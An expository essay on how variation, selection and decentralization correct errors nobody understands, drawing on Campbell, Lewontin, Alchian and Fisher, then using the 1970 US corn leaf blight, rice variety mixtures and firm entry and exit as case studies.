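# Variation and decentralization as conditions for correcting errors without understanding them

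## How trial and selection correct errors that nobody understands

Trial and selection can remove mistakes without anyone finding their cause. Many versions of a thing exist side by side, such as plants in a field, shops in a street, or ways of teaching children to read. The versions that do well spread, because they leave more offspring or because people copy them and invest in them, while the others dwindle. After enough rounds, the population has fewer of the mistakes it began with, even if none of its members ever knew what those mistakes were. Biologists use this process to explain why organisms suit their surroundings. Psychologists have offered similar explanations for the growth of knowledge, and economists for the survival of firms.

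The process has three parts. *Variation* means differences among the things being tried that affect how well they do. *Selection* is any process by which variants that do worse shrink or disappear while those that do better grow or are copied. *Retention* is the keeping and spreading of what selection favoured, whether by inheritance, imitation or investment. *Decentralization* is a separate matter of who makes the choices. It means that many parties each choose for themselves and bear the result, but it does not make them choose differently. A thousand farmers, each free to plant anything, may all buy the same seed. Because variation and decentralization often occur together, it is easy to credit one with the effects of the other.

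### Campbell on blind variation

The psychologist Donald Campbell set out the general scheme in his 1960 paper "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes". In his account of thinking, a person with a new problem tries ideas without knowing which will work, and keeps the ones that pass some test. Although the scheme looks Darwinian, Simonton (2022) points out in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that Campbell did not cite Darwin and drew on philosophical writers such as Bain, who published before Darwin presented his theory.

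Fifteen years later Campbell (1975), in *On the Conflicts Between Biological and Social Evolution*, applied the scheme to whole societies. He found variation easy to explain, since people always alter a custom as they pass it on, by accident or because they think they know better, but selection was harder. The physical world selects tools and weapons fairly directly, because a bad spear fails in use, but it does not test moral rules or beliefs about gods in this way. Campbell had to suppose that groups with more serviceable rules conquered or converted their neighbours, or that the neighbours imitated whichever group looked prosperous. He called this kind of imitation a "vicarious selector" and admitted that it can go wrong, since the borrowed feature may have had nothing to do with the prosperity.

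Retention is the requirement that matters most for errors nobody understands. People who do not know why a tradition works cannot tell its useful parts from its useless ones, so they have to pass on everything. Campbell accepted that many useless recipes would therefore be passed on with the useful ones, but in return a society may gain "a tradition wiser than any of the persons transmitting it". He compared such a tradition to the eye, which works although none of its cells is aware of its design. This wisdom always reflects past conditions. When conditions change, people who never knew why a practice worked have little way to tell that it has stopped working until those who follow it begin to fail.

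Most of the argument over Campbell's scheme has been about the word "blind". Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, distinguishes several meanings. Variation is undirected if a variant's chance of appearing does not depend on whether it would be useful. It is random, in a strict sense, if all variants are equally likely. It is unjustified if nobody knows beforehand which variants will prove worthwhile. Genetic mutation is undirected but not random in this strict sense, since some stretches of a genome mutate more often than others. Human attempts are usually directed, as when an engineer tries the designs she thinks promising. *Why Blind-Variation Selective-Retention is an Inappropriate Explanatory Framework for Creativity* (2014), a comment on Simonton's version of the theory, argues that variation and selection is a useful explanation where no mechanism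 preferentially produces good variants, and that human minds seem to have such mechanisms.

This is a strong objection to a theory of creativity but a much weaker one to the claim about errors. Only perfect guidance makes selection superfluous, as Kronfeldner observes about the theory that organisms acquire useful traits directly from their environment. Reformers and investors with excellent reasons for their plans still fail, and selection can correct their mistakes so long as their variation is unjustified, which is the weakest of the three senses. But people guided by the same theory tend to try similar things, which leaves fewer alternatives to select from.

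### Lewontin's conditions

A decade after Campbell's first paper, the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations. While all three hold, the population evolves. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes this as perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the subject and offers two new formulations.

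Lewontin required very little else. Any mechanism of inheritance will do, including cultural inheritance, as long as the correlation between parent and offspring exists. Selection does not require competition for scarce resources either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. The units that undergo selection do not have to be organisms.

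His simplest example comes from experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues, who mixed RNA with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutant molecules, some of which replicated faster than the original type. One mutant resisted a chemical that interferes with RNA synthesis. With the chemical present, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. At those rates, a mutant that starts as one molecule in a thousand would outnumber the original within 41 minutes, because the original doubles ten times while the mutant doubles more than twenty. The population adapted to the chemical even though nothing in the test tube could diagnose the problem.

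In the control condition, without the chemical, both types doubled every 1.0 minutes. The molecules still differed, but the difference did not affect how fast they multiplied, so selection could not favor either type. Variety protects a population against a particular threat only if the variants differ in a way that affects how well they withstand it.

### Alchian's firms

Alchian (1950) had already brought a version of this idea to economics in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, which set out to dispense with the standard assumption that firms maximize profit. He argued that when nobody can foresee outcomes, each action has a range of possible results, and a firm can't use the rule "choose the action with the maximum profit" to decide which range to prefer. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of the paper, traces his preoccupation with uncertainty to his work in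 military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation.

Alchian's alternative was selection by a firm's surroundings rather than by the firm itself. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning or luck led them to act as they did. To show how little foresight this requires, he first assumed there was none. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might call them wise. If the petrol supplies then shift to another road, some of the stranded travellers can start again, and the pattern of traffic changes although no traveller has changed course. The travellers don't need to be clever for this to work, but they do need to take different roads. If there were ten roads and everyone followed the same guess about which to take,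 everyone would run out of petrol nine times in ten.

An industry can adapt to higher wages even if no firm decides to. When wages rise, every employer might tell an investigator that they have not adjusted their workforce. The industry's average amount of labour per unit of capital may still fall, because firms that happened to use less labour now have lower costs than their competitors and are more likely to survive.

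Alchian then allowed for purposeful behavior. Managers copy whatever seems to have worked for others, which is how conventional markups and accounting ratios come about. Their copies are often imperfect, but some of the imperfections turn out to be improvements, and other managers copy those. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. He was much less hopeful that a single firm could find the best course by trial and error. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of the rock it is on, but to reach the top of the mound it may first have to go down. Many grasshoppers scattered over the mound avoid this difficulty as a group, since one of them may have started on the highest rock.

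Alchian himself points out that survivors need only be better than their actual competitors, and so may not be very good, since the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". In his account, selection can also pick only from the actions that somebody tried. According to *One analogy can hide another*, mainstream economists have nonetheless valued the paper as a defence of profit maximization, and evolutionary economists for reviving their own tradition. Given these two limits, the text gives more support to the evolutionary economists.

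Luck is the other limit on selection. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the two players are level again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years. A firm that has lasted a century may therefore owe its age to chance, and its imitators may be copying nothing of value. Selection over many firms and many rounds reduces this problem, but the practices of any one survivor are still not a reliable guide to what works.

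### How much selection gains in a round

The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher connected the speed of selection to the amount of variation in 1930. A simple version of his result covers variants that reproduce in separate rounds and copy themselves exactly. Let *p* stand for a variant's share of the population and *w* for its fitness, meaning the number by which it multiplies in one round. The mean fitness *m* is the sum of *p* × *w* over all the variants. After one round each variant's share has become *p* × *w* / *m*, so the new mean is the sum of *p* × *w*² divided by *m*. Subtracting the old mean gives

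gain in mean fitness = (sum of *p* × *w*² − *m*²) / *m* = variance in fitness / mean fitness.

If two variants have fitness 1.1 and 1.0 and each makes up half the population, the mean fitness is 1.05. Each variant lies 0.05 from the mean, so the variance is 0.0025, and the gain in mean fitness is 0.0025 / 1.05, or about 0.0024. Counting directly gives the same answer, since the better variant's share rises from 50% to 52.4%, which raises the mean from 1.05 to about 1.0524. A population with only one variant has zero variance and therefore zero gain, whether its fitness is high or low. It can grow or shrink, but selection within it cannot improve it.

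Running the two-variant example forward shows a second property of the result.

| Rounds completed | Share of the better variant | Mean fitness | Gain in the next round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50.0% | 1.0500 | 0.00238 |
| 10 | 72.2% | 1.0722 | 0.00187 |
| 25 | 91.6% | 1.0916 | 0.00071 |
| 50 | 99.2% | 1.0992 | 0.00008 |

Selection uses up the variance it depends on. By the fiftieth round the population is almost as fit as it can get, and the gain per round is about a thirtieth of what it was at the start. This does no harm while conditions stay the same. But if they reverse after round 50 and the inferior variant becomes the better one, that variant starts from a share of under 1% and needs another fifty rounds to match the other's share. If it has died out, the population cannot recover until a new variant appears. Alchian's stranded travellers could wait in their cars until the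 petrol came back, but bankrupt firms and extinct strains are no longer there when conditions change back.

Strong selection can eliminate alternatives quickly. Lewontin gives the example of two types of evening primrose pollen, one of which has a 2.7 to 1 advantage in fertilization. If nothing opposes it, that advantage cuts the frequency of the inferior gene by a factor of ten in 2.3 generations. He concludes that biologists should hardly ever find such differences in nature unless some other pressure maintains them.

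New variants therefore have to keep arriving, but variation must be limited so that good variants are retained. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, compare this balance to a crystal forming in a solution. If the solution is too hot, molecules leave the surface as fast as they join it, and no order lasts. At absolute zero, nothing moves, so no order can begin. Variation and retention conflict in the same way in a population. If copying is so inaccurate that offspring barely resemble their parents, a good variant disappears before it can spread.

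*Chapter 17 Notes*, which accompany an evolution textbook, explain that Fisher meant his theorem to give only the part of the increase in mean fitness that comes from selection acting on gene frequencies, not the total change that people often take it to predict. The simple version above has the same restriction. A worse climate or a new competitor can lower mean fitness faster than selection raises it. Fitness is also only whatever makes a variant multiply, and a firm may multiply by doing something its neighbours have good reason to dislike.

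### What independence adds

The variance result concerns steady differences in performance. But many important errors show up all at once, in a drought or a financial panic, and then it matters whether the variants fail together.

Suppose ten variants each have a 10% chance of failing in a given shock. The expected loss is one variant, whether the ten are identical or completely independent. If they are identical, all ten survive 90% of shocks and all ten fail in the rest. If they are independent, at least one fails in about 65% of shocks, but the chance that all ten fail is only one in ten billion. Someone who counted only how often any variant failed would therefore prefer the identical set.

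When one of ten different variants fails, nine remain, and whoever suffered the loss can switch to one of them without knowing why it survived. If the same shock returns, it does less harm. This can't happen in a *monoculture*, a population in which every member relies on the same variant. Its average losses may be no higher than those of a varied population, but its members survive or fail together, so a shock either leaves the weakness undiscovered or leaves no working variant to copy.

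Real variants are seldom identical or fully independent. They have *correlated errors*, mistakes that tend to fall on the same occasions, often because of a *shared component*, a part common to things that look different. A standard piece of statistics turns the degree of correlation into an *effective number of variants*. If the results of *N* variants have equal variance and each pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average is (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) / *N* times the variance of a single one. For fully independent variants the multiplier would be one divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives

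effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

Ten variants count as ten if they are uncorrelated and as one if they are perfectly correlated. A correlation of 0.1 reduces their effective number to 5.3, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 1.8. Adding more variants of the same kind does little to help, because the effective number never exceeds 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5 the limit is 2, and a hundred variants have an effective number of 1.98.

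The formula describes averages, so it can mislead anyone worried about total loss. Suppose ten variants form two groups of five, where each group depends on its own shared component and each component fails with probability 0.1, independently of the other. The average correlation across all pairs is 4/9, the effective number is exactly 2, and all ten variants fail together in 1% of shocks. Now suppose the ten variants have no groups. In four shocks out of nine, a common hazard makes them all survive or all fail, and in the other five, each survives or fails independently. The correlation, the effective number and the expected loss of one in ten are unchanged, but all ten variants now fail together in about 4.4% of shocks. The chance that anything survives depends on what the variants share, which a single correlation figure does not show.

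### Variety and separate deciders

Variety and decentralization can each exist without the other, which gives four arrangements.

| | Different choices | One choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Many deciders** | Firms enter a trade with different methods; some fail, and others copy the survivors. | Farmers choose separately but plant seed with the same hidden weakness, as American corn growers did before the leaf blight of 1970. |
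| **One decider** | A government runs several programmes side by side and keeps the ones that work. | A government imposes one programme everywhere, or a company runs one system for all its users. |

In the right-hand column, there are no alternatives to select from, however many people made the choice. Separate farmers who made the same choice each bear their own losses, but in the same season. Variety then has to come from outside, or somebody has to understand the fault and repair it.

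A single decider can escape that column by experimenting. In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) urged the United States and other modern nations to try out programmes, learn whether they worked, and then keep, imitate, modify or discard them. He did not ask for decentralization. His approach does require a sound measure of success and a decider willing to call its own programme a failure. Campbell conceded that the available criteria were multiple and imperfect. If a central evaluator uses a bad measure, it judges every trial by that measure, and variety among the programmes does not correct it. Separate deciders may judge by different standards, and those who lose their own money have some reason to stop.

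Trials can also follow one another in time. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) describes a single system whose features vary at random. States that make it less persistent soon change, while states that make it more persistent last, so improvements can accumulate without a population of rivals. *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, on whether the Earth's biosphere regulates itself, argues however that a single biosphere cannot evolve by natural selection at its own level. Survival alone filters out the biospheres that failed but does not explain why any of them would tend to improve. Improvement requires some mechanism inside the system, such as selection among its parts. A lone decider can use trial and error only if it survives its failures. A company that withdraws a bad product can try another, but it cannot try again after a mistake that ends the company.

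Selection can also work poorly in the upper left cell. Campbell (1975) argued in *The Conflict Between Social and Biological Evolution* that natural selection needs steady pressure over long periods on large numbers of units, each too small to alter the conditions that all of them face. Neighbourhood laundries fit that description far better than nations do. There are too few nations, and each affects the others so much that a change in one can change what counts as success for the rest. Retention also reduces variety. When every firm copies the most successful one, there are as many deciders as before, but their choices converge, and the trade moves from the left column to the right without anyone having ordered it to.

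A single AI model, or the company that runs it, can now make or shape decisions that many people used to make separately. This raises the question of whether selection can still correct errors that nobody has diagnosed when those decisions pass to a few companies, or to models whose mistakes researchers have found to be correlated.

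## The 1970 corn leaf blight in the United States

In the summer of 1970 a fungal disease, southern corn leaf blight, spread from Florida to Minnesota and destroyed about 15% of the American corn crop. Farmers had chosen their seed independently, from many companies and brands, but most of it shared one genetic component that made the plants highly susceptible to a new strain of the fungus. By 1972 the epidemic was over and corn yields were at a record high.

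### A cheaper way to make hybrid seed

Hybrid corn comes from crossing two inbred lines. Breeders create each line by self-pollinating corn for generations until the plants are nearly identical. The hybrid can yield much more than either parent, but its offspring lose much of this advantage, so farmers buy new seed every year. Hybrids took over nearly all of the Corn Belt by the end of the 1930s (Curry, 2022, *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography*). To produce the seed, a company plants two inbred lines side by side and has to stop one of them from pollinating itself. For decades, workers did this by walking the rows and pulling off that line's tassels, which hold the pollen.

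A variety of corn from Texas made it unnecessary to remove tassels by hand, because its cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, made the tassels sterile. Corn inherits its cytoplasm from the mother plant, so a breeder could pollinate Texas plants with a favourite inbred line, then pollinate each generation of offspring with the same line until almost all the genes in the nucleus came from it. This produced a version of the line with no working pollen. A "restorer" gene from the other parent then made the farmer's hybrid plants fertile again. Other sources of sterile cytoplasm existed, but Shike's *When the Corn Died* explains that companies preferred the Texas source because its sterility did not break down in hot weather. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* estimates that 85% to 90% of American corn contained Texas cytoplasm by 1970.

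Seed companies converged on the Texas cytoplasm without being ordered to. Margins on seed were thin, and a company that kept pulling tassels had higher costs than its competitors. The market favoured the cytoplasm for about a decade, because its flaw did no harm until a fungus appeared that could exploit it.

Counting varieties would not have revealed the problem. *Crop seeds, part 1*, a radio report by Heistad (1984), described catalogues full of brand names and variety numbers for seeds that contained much the same genetic material from one firm to the next. The nuclear genes were fairly concentrated. According to Duvick's *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve*, six inbred lines contributed to the hybrids on 71% of the hybrid corn area in 1970. The cytoplasm was far more concentrated. Bauer's estimate implies a 72% to 81% chance that two acres of corn picked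 at random both carried the Texas type, so the effective number of variants was close to one for any threat that acted through the cytoplasm.

### How the toxin worked

Before 1970 American growers knew southern corn leaf blight as a minor disease. Condon, Leng and colleagues (2013) report in *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* that race T, the strain responsible for the epidemic, has about 1.2 million letters of DNA that the older race O lacks. The extra DNA includes the genes for making T-toxin, a poison that race O cannot make.

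T-toxin is so destructive to Texas corn because this corn has a protein, URF13, that ordinary corn lacks. The gene for URF13 formed by accident from pieces of two mitochondrial genes and one chloroplast gene. Mitochondria supply the cell with energy, partly by holding hydrogen ions on one side of an inner membrane and letting them back through in a controlled way. URF13 sits in that membrane. According to research reviewed in *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* (Arun, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2011), the toxin interacts with URF13 and makes the membrane leak hydrogen and calcium ions, so the mitochondrion can no longer turn its fuel into usable energy.

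The same protein is associated with the sterility, although when Arun and colleagues wrote, biologists had still not worked out exactly how it stops pollen from developing. When breeders chose the sterility because it was useful, they therefore also chose a fatal vulnerability to the blight. The restorer gene restored the hybrids' pollen but did not protect their leaves. The hybrids' nuclear genes differed in ways that affected yield and resistance to many other diseases, but these differences gave little protection against the blight.

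### The spread and the losses

The first reports of the blight in 1970 came from southern Florida in February. By mid-June the disease had covered all of Florida and most of Mississippi, and winds carried its spores north into the Corn Belt, where farmers had already planted. In warm, wet weather the fungus could produce a new generation every ten days. Doyle (2001) writes in *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President*, a chapter from his critical 1985 book on the seed industry, that some stands of corn died within ten days of infection. By late August the blight had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario. Drought reduced the damage in the western Corn Belt.

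Estimates of the damage differ. The July forecast was 83.1 bushels an acre, and the December estimate of the harvest was 71.7. Bauer puts the shortfall at about 700 million bushels out of a forecast 4.8 billion, but he includes the effect of the drought. Pataky (2020), in *The Corn Blight of 1970*, reports that average yield fell 16% from 1969 and attributes the fall largely to the blight. Doyle's figure of 1.02 billion bushels seems too high, since it would be more than a fifth of the forecast crop and he himself puts the loss at 15%. Losses also varied widely between states. Some southern states lost more than half their corn, while northern states that escaped the blight had better yields than usual.

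### Warnings before the epidemic

The earliest warning came from the Philippines, where two plant breeders reported in 1962 and 1965 that the fungus was severely damaging hybrids with Texas cytoplasm. They had seen the damage as early as 1957. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, says the new race, race T, was discovered in the Philippines in 1961. Two Americans followed up the reports. Donald Duvick, a corn breeder at the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, replied in 1965 that he knew of no such difference in the United States, and suggested that the Philippine environment had exaggerated a slight loss of vigour. Arthur Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, had already tested the same inbred lines in 1963, with both Texas and normal cytoplasm. He found no difference and did not publish. His comparison was well designed, but it could not have revealed the weakness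 because he did not have race T.

A second warning came from a different fungus. In 1967 Gayle Worf, a plant pathologist at the University of Wisconsin, examined a seed producer's sick corn and found a disease that he and his colleagues called yellow leaf blight. The following year he noticed that in seed fields the sterile mother plants were badly blighted while the father plants were almost healthy. He and Deane Arny then planted pairs of inbreds that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm. In each pair, the inbred with Texas cytoplasm was susceptible and the one with normal cytoplasm was resistant. Worf tells the story in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025). Biologists later found that the toxin of the yellow leaf blight fungus also acts on URF13, so the trial had detected the weakness behind the 1970 epidemic two years before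 it happened.

In the fall of 1968 Worf presented the result to seed producers and suggested going back to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable sites. A man at the back, who Worf later learned was the trade's chief distributor of inbred seed, stood up and asked, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?" Other members of the trade had helped with the research, and at least one company, Funk Brothers, changed course on its own. Doyle reports that it noticed as early as 1968 that the popular hybrids were becoming more vulnerable to insects and to milder strains of blight, and switched its production back to an older kind. The company was free to act on its own suspicion, without identifying URF13 or persuading the rest of the industry.

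Hooker's group isolated race T from an Illinois field in September 1969. In the spring of 1970, Hooker wrote that although the hybrids came from many inbred lines, the cytoplasm of the American crop was "essentially uniform", and that most of the crop was now exposed. By then the companies had produced that season's seed. Iowa farmers later sued about sixty seed companies, alleging that officials had known of the susceptibility before 1969. The state's supreme court dismissed the case as an improper class action, and some farmers who sued again individually received settlements that covered their court costs. Hooker maintained that the companies had not known in time to change production or warn their customers.

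### How much of the recovery was selection

Seed producers ended the epidemic by returning to seed with normal cytoplasm and using workers to pull the tassels. Normal seed still existed partly because breeders needed it to maintain their Texas lines. A sterile inbred line makes no pollen, so breeders can keep it going only by pollinating it with a fertile copy of the same line. They had therefore kept normal lines in breeding plots even after the Texas lines displaced them from the fields.

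Farmers had some evidence to go on without help from pathologists. Terry Williams, then a new research scientist at Pioneer, had given his father enough seed of an untried hybrid with normal cytoplasm to plant 15 acres in Indiana. The field stood out so much that farmers drove from all over to find out what he had done differently. The seed market showed the ordinary signs of rewarding a variant that survived. Funk Brothers announced a 17% price rise in October 1970, and in 1971 some growers paid two or three times the market price for resistant seed, and thieves hijacked a truckload of it.

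On its own, though, this process would have been clumsy. A farmer who wanted to copy a neighbour's healthy field would have bought the same hybrid by name, but the name did not indicate which cytoplasm the seed contained. If he saved seed from the healthy plants, he would lose much of the hybrid's advantage, so he had to wait for a company to produce more, and the company had to know which seed to produce. If companies had dropped every hybrid that failed, they would have discarded good inbred lines along with the susceptible cytoplasm.

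By the late summer of 1970, while the blight was still spreading, corn pathologists had finished the experiments that identified its cause and a potential solution. Their diagnosis let companies avoid that waste by keeping their best lines and changing only the cytoplasm. Companies grew extra seed over the winter in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina, but they could not replace all the susceptible seed in one year. Doyle reports that by the spring of 1971 there was enough new resistant seed for about 23% of the crop. Shike gives about half, but includes partially resistant seed. Companies sold Midwestern farmers blends that were supposedly half resistant and half susceptible, and sent pure Texas seed to drier and cooler states that had escaped the worst of the disease.

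The blight was light in 1971, but this is poor evidence that either selection or diagnosis had already fixed the crop. Outside the deep South, growers planted 5% to 20% more resistant seed than expected, with relatively more of it in places that the blight had hit hard. But Bauer considers the weather the most important factor. Farmers planted early, and cool, dry weather from mid-July to mid-August held back the fungus and helped the corn. Yields were the highest on record, although about 55% of the Corn Belt acreage surveyed in late August had slight or mild infections. By 1972 seed companies had enough resistant seed for everyone, and the average yield was 10% higher than in any earlier year.

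The lasting repair was mostly due to diagnosis, but the diagnosis depended on surviving variety. The pathologists found the cause by comparing lines that differed only in their cytoplasm, and the companies could act on the finding because they still had the normal lines to multiply. Farmers' choice of seed gave the companies a strong incentive to do so. If the crop had had only one kind of cytoplasm, the pathologists would have had nothing to compare and no replacement to recommend.

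### A mistake or bad luck

The usual account of the epidemic took shape in 1972. *The Impacts of the Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemics of 1970-1971* (Ullstrup, 1972) reviewed the two seasons, and *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (National Research Council, 1972), the report of a National Academy of Sciences committee, examined the wider problem. The committee's report said that American corn plants had in one sense become "as alike as identical twins", so that whatever made one susceptible made them all susceptible. It found most other major crops "impressively uniform" as well, and traced this to economic and legal pressures, such as food companies' preference for one kind of crop. It recommended growing more varieties widely, breeding from more diverse stock, and increasing government efforts to collect and describe the world's disappearing seeds. Bruns (2017) repeated the lesson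 and warned the seed business never to purify a crop's genetics to such an extent again.

In *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024) reject the idea that breeders and seed companies made a grievous error. They call the epidemic an "unlucky consequence" of an advance that made seed production more efficient, and they present its quick end as a success for public research.

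Some of the evidence supports them. Hooker thought it "most unusual" for cytoplasm to play a major role in a plant's reaction to disease, because nuclear genes determined it in almost every other known case. A breeder in 1965 who worried about uniformity would have had good reason to look at the nucleus first. Condon and colleagues also found genetic evidence consistent with race T having arisen only once.

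But a similar accident had happened a generation earlier. In the 1940s farmers across the United States were growing oats with a newly introduced gene that protected them from crown rust. A close relative of the corn blight fungus produced a toxin that harmed plants carrying this gene, and the disease destroyed oats in twenty states. The yellow leaf blight trial was a more direct warning. Historians and activists have objected to the praise for public research too. Curry describes the sociologist Jack Kloppenburg's argument that the public research system had helped endanger the crop by subordinating itself to private seed companies.

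Nobody could have predicted when a fungus would acquire T-toxin, but the seed companies' choices determined how much corn it could then attack. If half the crop had carried Texas cytoplasm instead of seven-eighths, and each Texas acre had suffered the same damage, the loss would have been about 9% instead of 16%. It would probably have been even lower, since the fungus would have had fewer susceptible plants to multiply on. For that protection, the companies would have had to pay to detassel the other fields every year, against an event that might never have come. Balint-Kurti and Pataky are right that the companies were not obviously foolish to refuse. But their strongest point, that the danger was unforeseeable, is also the best reason to keep some variety whose value nobody can yet specify.

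Genetic variety would not have protected the corn unless the plants varied in their susceptibility to the blight. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) recounts that American chestnut trees were genetically varied but shared a susceptibility to one fungus, which nearly wiped them out.

### Mixing varieties in one field

In an experiment with rice in China's Yunnan Province, published in *Nature* in 2000, Youyong Zhu and colleagues tested whether the right kind of variation could suppress a disease before it became an epidemic. Farmers there liked glutinous rice, which sold for more, but planted only tiny plots of it because it was highly susceptible to rice blast, another airborne fungal disease. They planted most of their land with a resistant hybrid. The researchers worked with thousands of small farmers to plant four rows of the hybrid between single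 rows of glutinous rice, and planted fields of just one variety for comparison.

Blast on the glutinous rice was 94% less severe in the mixed fields, according to Berkelaar's (2004) summary of the paper. The glutinous rice yielded almost twice as much as it did alone, and the hybrid yielded as much as it did alone. By the end of the two-year experiment, the farmers had stopped using fungicides. They could easily keep the two grains apart because they harvested by hand, which a farmer with a combine harvester could not do.

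Several things may have contributed. Spores had to travel farther between susceptible plants, and the glutinous plants stood taller than the hybrid, perhaps in drier air. Preliminary results also showed many strains of the fungus in the mixed fields, while one or a few strains dominated the single-variety fields. *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus to rice subspecies* (2016) proposes that each of the two types of rice hosted fungi that had specialized in it and were less virulent on the other. Not every combination of varieties worked, so farmers could not rely on mixing varieties at random.

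The idea came from farmers, some of whom had been planting traditional varieties in a band around their paddies of hybrid rice. *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (Mew, Borromeo and Hardy, 2001) describes how scientists tested this practice in an experiment and passed it back to farmers. According to agro.biodiver.se's *Feet of clay* (2007), the area under mixtures grew from 3,300 hectares in 1999 to more than 200,000 in 2002. Zhu's *Cultivating Biodiversity for Disease Control, a Case Study in China* adds that some farmers altered the recommended design to suit their needs, and that the method was helping to revive traditional varieties that would sicken if planted alone. A 2024 study, *Rice Varieties Intercropping Induced Soil Metabolic and Microbial Recruiting to Enhance the Rice Blast (Magnaporthe Oryzae) Resistance*, found a smaller but still substantial benefit.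 Mixing cut the share of diseased panicles, the grain-bearing heads, from 22% to 9% in a susceptible glutinous variety, but made no significant difference to the resistant hybrid beside it.

Trials with wheat blast were less encouraging. *Mix and manage* (2024) reports three years of yields without fungicide under heavy disease. Grown alone, a susceptible variety yielded 1,357 kilograms per hectare, a moderately tolerant one 2,155, and a resistant one 2,822. The right-hand column below shows what each mixture would have yielded if each variety in it had yielded as much as it did alone.

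| Mixture | Measured yield (kg/ha) | Yield expected from the shares alone (kg/ha) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-thirds susceptible, one-third tolerant | 1,662 | 1,620 |
| Two-thirds susceptible, one-third resistant | 1,890 | 1,840 |
| Two-thirds tolerant, one-third resistant | 2,497 | 2,375 |
| One-third tolerant, two-thirds resistant | 2,630 | 2,602 |

The mixtures did only 1% to 5% better than the average of their component varieties grown alone, and none beat the resistant variety grown alone. A farmer who knows which disease is coming should plant a variety that resists it, if she has one. A mixture is more useful when she doesn't know which disease to expect, or when, as in Yunnan, she wants to grow the susceptible crop for other reasons.

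Neither kind of mixture requires many decision-makers. In Japan, the government of Niigata Prefecture produces seed of four nearly identical lines of Koshihikari rice that differ in their resistance to blast, and blends them by machine. After trials in more than a thousand fields, the prefecture switched its entire Koshihikari crop, 94,000 hectares, to the blend in 2005, according to *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (2022). Every farmer received the same seed from one authority, but that seed was itself a mixture of lines.

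### Keeping unused variants in reserve

Breeders who want uniform fields can still maintain genetic diversity by keeping other varieties in reserve and by replacing varieties regularly. In 1981 Duvick sent questionnaires to the leaders of 125 American breeding programmes for five crops and received 101 replies. The corn breeders alone reported 454 hybrids on the market and another 7,642 varieties in advanced trials. Most would never become popular, but farmers would accept almost any of them if it resisted a new disease. Duvick also pointed to what he called "genetic diversity in time". A corn hybrid lasted about seven years before a better one replaced it, so a pathogen that adapted to a popular hybrid might not have that host for long.

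Breeders had already drawn on these reserves, though nobody could have predicted which part of them would be useful. When a new virus reached the southern Corn Belt, breeders found resistance in high-yielding inbred lines with some Cuban ancestry. Several ordinary Corn Belt lines resisted another new disease, sorghum downy mildew, while a series of exotic lines from the Caribbean and Central America had no resistance.

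Duvick worked for the largest corn seed company, and his respondents were describing their own stocks, so his optimism calls for some caution. He found that the six leading inbred lines still contributed to 43% of the corn crop around 1980, down from 71% in 1970. Later changes are harder to follow because, as the National Research Council noted in 1993, seed companies closely guarded their sales figures and the Department of Agriculture had stopped collecting such data. Buyers then had less public information than in 1970 about how many of the seeds on offer shared a component.

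A large seed collection also doesn't protect crops in the field until breeders use it. China's national gene bank holds 27,059 samples of foxtail millet, but almost all the sterile lines used to make spring-sown hybrids trace back to a single line and its cytoplasm, according to *Genetic Diversity and Classification of the Cytoplasm of Chinese Elite Foxtail Millet* (2019). If a disease attacked plants with that cytoplasm, breeders could search the collection for a replacement, but farmers would already have lost a harvest.

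## How new firms and failing firms correct a market's mistakes

Seed companies ended the corn blight by returning to a kind of seed that breeders had kept in their plots. Few markets have a reserve like that. Their new variants come from people who start firms because they think they can do better than existing ones, and from existing firms that change what they do. Customers and lenders select among these variants through choices that make some firms grow and others shrink or close. Economists call the resulting movement of workers, capital and sales between firms *reallocation*.

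Alchian had almost no data when he described this kind of selection in 1950. Economists now have census records covering nearly every private employer in the United States, and can use them to estimate how much of an economy's improvement comes from entry, exit and reallocation.

### Competition as a way of finding things out

In a 1968 lecture, translated into English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), the economist Friedrich Hayek explained why a market needs so many trials. He treated competition as a way to discover facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. If somebody already knew which goods people wanted and who could make them most cheaply, competition would be a wasteful way to arrange production, just as nobody would hold a race if they already knew who would win. Textbook "perfect competition" assumes that people know these facts, so in Hayek's view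 it describes a market after competition has already revealed them.

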